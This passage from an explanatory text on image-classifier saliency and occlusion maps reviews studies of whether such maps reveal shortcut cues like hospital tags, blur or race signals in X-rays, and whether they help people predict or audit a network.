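The studies so far concern maps that fail by accident, but a person can also alter a network deliberately so that its maps mislead.

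### Heat on a tag that the network ignores

A map that always marks hospital tags would flag every network that relies on them, but it would also wrongly flag networks that don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both whether maps miss shortcuts that a network uses and whether they indicate shortcuts that it doesn't use. They used hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of bone development, knee X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut network learned to associate one class with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

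To check whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the cue's class, and as normal if no cue switched 10% or more.

The table shows how similar each map was to an ideal map that marks only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. A high number is better, except in the "tag ignored" columns, where a low number is better because the picture contains a tag but the network is normal.

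| Map | Hands: tag used | Hands: tag ignored | Hands: blur used | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: tag ignored | Dogs: blur used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

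The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they often looked much the same when the network ignored it. This was especially true on the dog photographs, where the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for the tag, but it tends to draw outlines whatever the network has learned, and a tag has sharp outlines.

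The measure may exaggerate these false alarms. The ideal map for a small tag is blank almost everywhere, so any mostly blank map will resemble it somewhat. All four methods use gradients, so the results don't show how well an occlusion map would do. If adding or covering a tag doesn't change a network's output, an occlusion map shouldn't mark the tag, unless the fill itself changes the score.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of pictures without any cue, since someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never look at a picture that contains it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between maps from normal networks and maps from networks that relied on the tag was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three methods produced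 noticeably different maps. But a person checking a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences matter.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task.

### Cues without a location

The scores for the blurred background are far lower than those for the tag. Some of this difference may come from the measure, because the ideal map for blur marks most of the picture, and a gradient map made of scattered dots can't match that well. But there is also a more basic problem, which is that a heatmap can only mark places, and texture, blur and noise can be everywhere at once.

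Suppose a network's score depends on how much of a picture is grainy, and the whole picture is grainy. If the grain adds 0.9 to the score and each of 49 cells contributes equally, covering any one cell lowers the score by 0.9/49, or about 0.018. The correct occlusion map is therefore one even colour, and a reader can't tell from it that the cue is grain.

A map made from a sample of random masks won't be perfectly flat. With 8,000 masks that show each cell half the time, the standard error of a cell's difference is about 0.0014, so the 49 values will typically range from about 0.015 to 0.022. If the program stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest, the map will show hot and cold spots that come entirely from the choice of masks.

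If a few grainy cells are enough for the full score, the occlusion map is blank. The fill can also supply the cue it is supposed to remove. Random pixels add grain, and a blurred or plain grey patch adds an area without fine detail, which might register as more blur in a network that relies on blur.

X-rays provide an example of information that isn't confined to one place. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

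The researchers then tried to find out which part of the image made this possible. They divided chest X-rays into a three-by-three grid and removed one cell at a time, which is an occlusion test with very large patches. No single removal made much difference, and in most cases one cell alone was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, as expected when different parts of the image carry the same information.

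Covering the regions that saliency maps had marked lowered the AUC for predicting race, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher, so those regions contained only some of the information. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the full image.

Removing one kind of detail throughout the image didn't isolate the cue either. The networks still did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when radiologists could no longer recognize them as X-rays. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur. Gichoya and colleagues also checked indirect explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave at most 0.65.

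These results don't rule out every indirect explanation. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately than age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, and did poorly at other institutions. It suggests those networks inferred race from other characteristics that vary between groups of patients. It is still unclear whether something similar happens in chest X-rays, and maps of location have not helped to settle the question.

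Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so predicting it wasn't a shortcut. The danger is that a network trained to detect disease might learn to use race without anyone intending it.

### Predicting what a network will answer

Whether a map helps people is a separate question from whether it marks the right pixels. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of saliency maps, distinguishes tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a tumour is present, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or reporting its biases. A map could help with one kind of task but not the other.

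Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well 1,150 online participants could predict a network's answers. Each person saw five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some people also saw a heatmap with each of the first five pictures. Nobody saw maps during the test, so a map could help only if people had learned something about the network from it. Another group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were made without using the network.

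One experiment repeated the husky and wolf task with a network that relied on the background. The network was wrong on half the pictures, so recognising the animals didn't help people predict its answers. In a second experiment, the network separated two families of plants by their leaves, and in a third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people predicted its answers correctly in the last of the three rounds.

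| What people saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Occlusion map | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, occlusion, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each helped by a statistically significant amount on the husky and wolf task. This supports the finding from the LIME experiment, and the study's design was better because separate groups saw the different maps. The maps made without the network didn't help. On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but occlusion did not. No map helped with the foxes. The study didn't test RISE.

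Colin and colleagues also found that maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. The deletion test can still have value, because it measures whether a map describes the network, not whether people can learn from it.

They suggest that the maps failed for foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise once a map points to it, but if a map points to a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the network uses its shape, colour or fur. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in the two classes. But the comparison involves only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

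### Noticing a shortcut without a hint

Knowing that a network has a flaw makes the flaw much easier to find. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested a more realistic situation by asking 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of gradient map. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

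For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of map. For one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most people who saw the second classifier said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. People rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A shortcut is harder to notice from a classifier's answers, because they are usually right.

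The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. It told only some of them that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The heatmap was SmoothGrad. Another group saw results from TCAV, which tests whether a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The median ratings were:

| | Normal classifier, no hint | Shortcut classifier, no hint | Normal classifier, with hint | Shortcut classifier, with hint |
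|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No group clearly rejected the shortcut classifier without a hint, and only the TCAV group did with one. Adebayo and colleagues see this as a strong reason to doubt that such tools work in practice.

The SmoothGrad maps may still have made people more cautious about the shortcut classifier. Without a hint, its median rating was 3 among people who saw maps and 4 among people who saw only answers, while the normal classifier's median was 4 in both groups. With a hint, people who saw maps rated the shortcut classifier lower, and the normal one higher, than people who saw only answers. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might release a classifier that its testers were unsure about. Neither study showed participants occlusion or random-mask maps.

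The LIME students were in an easier position because they had studied machine learning, the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked, and the two errors they saw fitted the snow explanation. Adebayo and colleagues recommend that someone who already suspects a cue make maps of pictures that contain it, for the class the cue is supposed to indicate.

A reader may also never see a picture with the cue. If a tag appears in 2% of pictures and someone looks at maps for 20 pictures chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none has the tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by dividing many pictures into meaningful segments and tabulating how much heat each kind of segment gets. This method detected planted shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small share of the pictures. A cue that covers the whole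 picture would be harder to find this way because it has no segment of its own.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also looks for patterns across a whole collection. It divides every picture into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of several networks. The search therefore depends less on one person's impression of a few maps, but each block must show roughly the same thing in every picture, as it might in carefully aligned X-rays.

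### Doctors reading brain scans

In clinical use, people mostly look at the marks on a scan to make a diagnosis, not to check the network. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding on head scans. Each person read 50 scans under three conditions: without AI, with an AI's answer, and with its answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

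When the advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right about 88% of the time. Readers were also more confident, though not significantly faster, and they rated the annotated advice as more useful than the answer alone.

The figure of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of being told the right answer. It also excludes the cases in which the AI was wrong, where a convincing annotation might do harm. In this trial, readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, which is a reason to help them recognise when the AI is right.

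The annotations helped people judge scans, but the trial did not test whether readers could tell what the AI had relied on. An annotation over a real bleed could persuade a radiologist to accept a correct answer even if the network had used the scanner type. Researchers could test this directly by planting a shortcut, such as a hospital tag, and giving radiologists annotated advice from one network that relies on it and another that doesn't. Content moderators face a similar problem with AI-generated photographs. Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with moderators, and they state that their results therefore don't show whether a map helps a person decide.
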